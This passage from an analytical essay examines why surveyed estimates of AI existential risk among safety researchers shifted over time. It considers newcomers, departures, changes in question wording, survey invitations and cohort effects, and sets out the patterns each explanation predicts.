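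Other people lowered their estimates. *My AI vibes are shifting* reports a drop from 5% to 1%, partly because the writer doubted that companies could keep paying for the chips and energy that continued growth would need. A commenter couldn't see how the reasons justified such a large drop. In answer to *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?*, one forum member reported a moderate fall because many more people now took the risk seriously, though shorter timelines had made the fall smaller. This person had also stopped worrying that the community were "cranks", since Hinton and Bengio agreed with them. Scott Alexander also lowered his estimate after the forecasting tournament.

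The spread of large language models also affected people differently. In a LessWrong discussion soon after GPT-4's release, one person had become more worried after realising how cheap and widely available advanced models would be. Another expected advanced AI sooner but had lowered their p(doom), because machines might learn what people mean by "good" before they could deceive anyone. A third had done most of their updating years earlier, after GPT-2.

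Even a series of estimates from one person can mislead. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives a higher figure than its author had published before, but most of the increase came from a new method of calculation. Over the previous year, the author had become more optimistic about stopping a rogue superintelligence in time, because the risks now seemed likelier to emerge gradually. Buck Shlegeris's estimates are also hard to compare. In 2021, a reader of Bensinger's survey noted that its averages were below Shlegeris's published estimate. Shlegeris's 2026 estimate of 35% covered only an AI takeover within ten years, so comparing it with his earlier estimate doesn't show whether he had become more or less worried.

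Conditional forecasts better show how much the speed of AI progress should affect estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a panel that estimated, in May and June of that year, the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid.

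If those were the only two possibilities, an expert who went from thinking rapid progress 25% likely to thinking it 75% likely would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 4% to 8%. A similar doubling among people already in the field would raise their estimate from 23% to 46%, which would fit the summit's mean if newcomers averaged about 27%. But many of those already in the field expected rapid progress before 2022, so they probably had less reason to revise their estimates.

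### Departures

If pessimists burned out and left, the average estimate would fall, but not by much. Suppose a quarter of the incumbents left, and their estimates had averaged 20 points higher than those of the incumbents who stayed. The incumbents' mean would fall by five points. Because the remaining incumbents would make up only 27% of the field, the overall mean would fall by about 1.4 points.

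Optimists may be more likely to leave. Someone who decides that the risk is 1% has less reason to turn down other work, and such departures would raise the average estimate. A commenter on the summit survey similarly argued that people who think advanced AI is very far away have less motivation to work their way up in AI safety, so leaders are likely to be unusually worried and to expect advanced AI unusually soon. Nobody has surveyed the people who left, but the arithmetic suggests that neither kind of departure explains much.

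### Changes in the question

The rise since Clarke and colleagues' survey may be larger than it looks, because the summit's question covered only the period to 2100. The survey's mean was 23% with no deadline and 12% for a catastrophe within 50 years. The summit's deadline was about 74 years away, so the fairest comparison is with a figure between those two, which gives a rise of 11 to 22 points.

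The two questions also covered different outcomes. The summit question included disasters unrelated to AI, and Clarke and colleagues' question included futures in which people survive but make poor use of AI, so the real rise could be larger or smaller than it appears.

Readers of the same forum can also disagree about what counts as doom. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents didn't consider disempowerment to be doom. These people would probably give lower estimates if asked for their "p(doom)" than if asked about extinction or disempowerment.

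How a survey asks for the probability can matter as much as the definition. In October 2022, 42 people, most of them readers of Astral Codex Ten, answered a survey that asked for the risk in two ways. Asked directly for the chance of catastrophe if someone invents advanced AI, they averaged 42%. They also gave probabilities for each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument, and combining those produced 22%. The gap between these answers, from the same people at the same time, was larger than the gap between the 2020 and 2021 surveys. Some respondents may have had routes to catastrophe in mind that Carlsmith's steps left out, but the format of a question can evidently change an average by about a factor of two even when nobody's views have changed.

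AI Impacts reduces this problem by repeating nearly identical questions in its surveys of machine-learning researchers, but the AI safety field has no comparable series of surveys. Differences in question wording could therefore obscure a fall in the field's estimates or exaggerate a rise.

### Who received an invitation

The summit's guest list may be the main reason no fall is visible. If newcomers were only 20% of respondents and averaged 25 points less than incumbents, they would have lowered the summit's mean by five points. Incumbents would then have averaged about 39% and newcomers about 14%. Across the whole field, where newcomers are 64%, the mean would be 23%.

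The 20% and the 25-point gap are invented, but they show how new members could lower the field's mean estimate from about 40% to 23% while a survey of its leaders still found 34%. The incumbents' estimates in this example almost exactly match those of Bensinger's respondents in 2021, so the mean could have fallen without any incumbent revising an estimate.

If newcomers are more worried than veterans, the invitations could also hide a rise in the estimates. Someone who quit a good job in 2024 because ChatGPT frightened them probably wasn't invited either. The selective guest list makes the summit a poor test of whether newcomers shifted the field's estimates in either direction.

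### Whether newcomers adopted their colleagues' views

Newcomers may have joined with low estimates and raised them before anyone surveyed them. A survey would then understate how much more likely people with low estimates had become to join the field.

The Harvard poll shows that one evening can substantially raise people's risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a March 2026 event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and the book's co-author, Nate Soares of MIRI, gave attendees the same survey before and after. The median estimate was in the 40–60% band before the event and about 70% afterwards among the 89 people who answered both times.

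The same people answered twice, so individuals did change their answers. But the audience had just heard one side presented at length, and some may have returned to their earlier views within a week.

The 2022 tournament is evidence against this, since its two sides didn't converge, although the organisers had expected them to, according to Astral Codex Ten. But its participants probably had more settled opinions than most newcomers do.

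Deference can also lower estimates. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, one respondent to the 2020 survey suggested that people with less expertise rely more on what they take to be the expert consensus. If experts understate their worries in public to avoid sounding strange, the people who defer to them will give estimates that are too low. Hinton's estimate also falls when he takes other people's opinions into account.

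Another reader proposed asking respondents for two estimates, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also takes into account what others think. The reader expected the second set of estimates to vary less. If newcomers' two estimates differed more than veterans' did, that would be good evidence that newcomers were getting part of their worry (or their calm) from colleagues.

### Why one survey can't separate the explanations

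Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that people who joined the field in 2019 put the risk of extinction at 40% on average, while people who joined in 2024 put it at 20%. The later cohort may have arrived with lower estimates. Or everyone may start low and gain four points a year from colleagues and reading, in which case the 2019 cohort is higher because it has spent seven years in the field rather than two. This survey can't separate the two explanations, because when everyone answers in the same year, the year someone joined determines how long they have been in the field.

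A second survey doesn't completely solve this. In 2031, the 2024 cohort might average 40% and the 2019 cohort 60%. That fits the theory that people gain four points for each year in the field. But the same averages would appear if each cohort joined with less conviction than the one before while alarming news added four points a year to everybody's estimate. The year of the survey always equals the year of entry plus the years since, so even repeated surveys can't separate steady trends in the three.

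Age also complicates the comparison, because recent recruits are often young. If young people give different estimates from older ones for reasons unrelated to AI safety, a simple comparison of cohorts would include that difference. A survey could partly separate the effects of age and cohort by comparing 45-year-olds who switched careers in 2024 with 25-year-olds who joined the same year.

Separating the trends requires information from outside the field. Estimates from machine-learning researchers who never joined it could show how much the news had moved people in general. Their mean estimate rose by about two percentage points between AI Impacts' surveys of 2023 and 2024. If the same news moved safety researchers by the same amount, any change beyond that over the same period would need another explanation. That is a big assumption, because the two groups read very different things.

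### What the distributions show

The explanations differ more in the patterns they predict than in their effect on the mean.

| Explanation | Effect on the survey mean | What the answers should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Less worried newcomers joined | Lowers it | More low answers and a wider spread, perhaps with the same median |
| Incumbents became more worried | Raises it | The same people give higher numbers than before |
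| Pessimists left | Lowers it slightly | Fewer very high answers among long-standing members |
| Optimists left | Raises it slightly | Fewer very low answers among long-standing members |
| The question changed | Either | Newcomers and veterans both shift when given the other wording |
| Organisers invited mostly veterans | Keeps it near the veterans' mean | Invited leaders differ from a random sample of members |
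| Newcomers adopted colleagues' views | Brings it closer to the veterans' mean | The gap between newcomers and veterans shrinks with time in the field |

The published data allow only a rough check of the first pattern. Bensinger released his respondents' individual answers, anonymised. The summit's organisers published summary figures and a chart. Clarke and colleagues published an abbreviated write-up and offered the full results on request, so the overall spread of their respondents' p(doom) answers is harder to compare.

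No published estimate from the summit was below 5%, so there is no sign of a new group of low answers there. The median was 25%, slightly below Bensinger's 30% and well above Clarke and colleagues' 10%. This is some evidence against the idea that newcomers lowered the estimates, but less worried newcomers in junior jobs wouldn't have been at the summit.

In the summit survey, the most common range was 20–29%, and a second cluster of answers was at 50% and above. Newcomers and earlier entrants with different average estimates could produce these two clusters, but so could two schools of thought that predate 2022, such as MIRI's and everyone else's. The organisers would need to add the year each respondent entered the field to distinguish these explanations.
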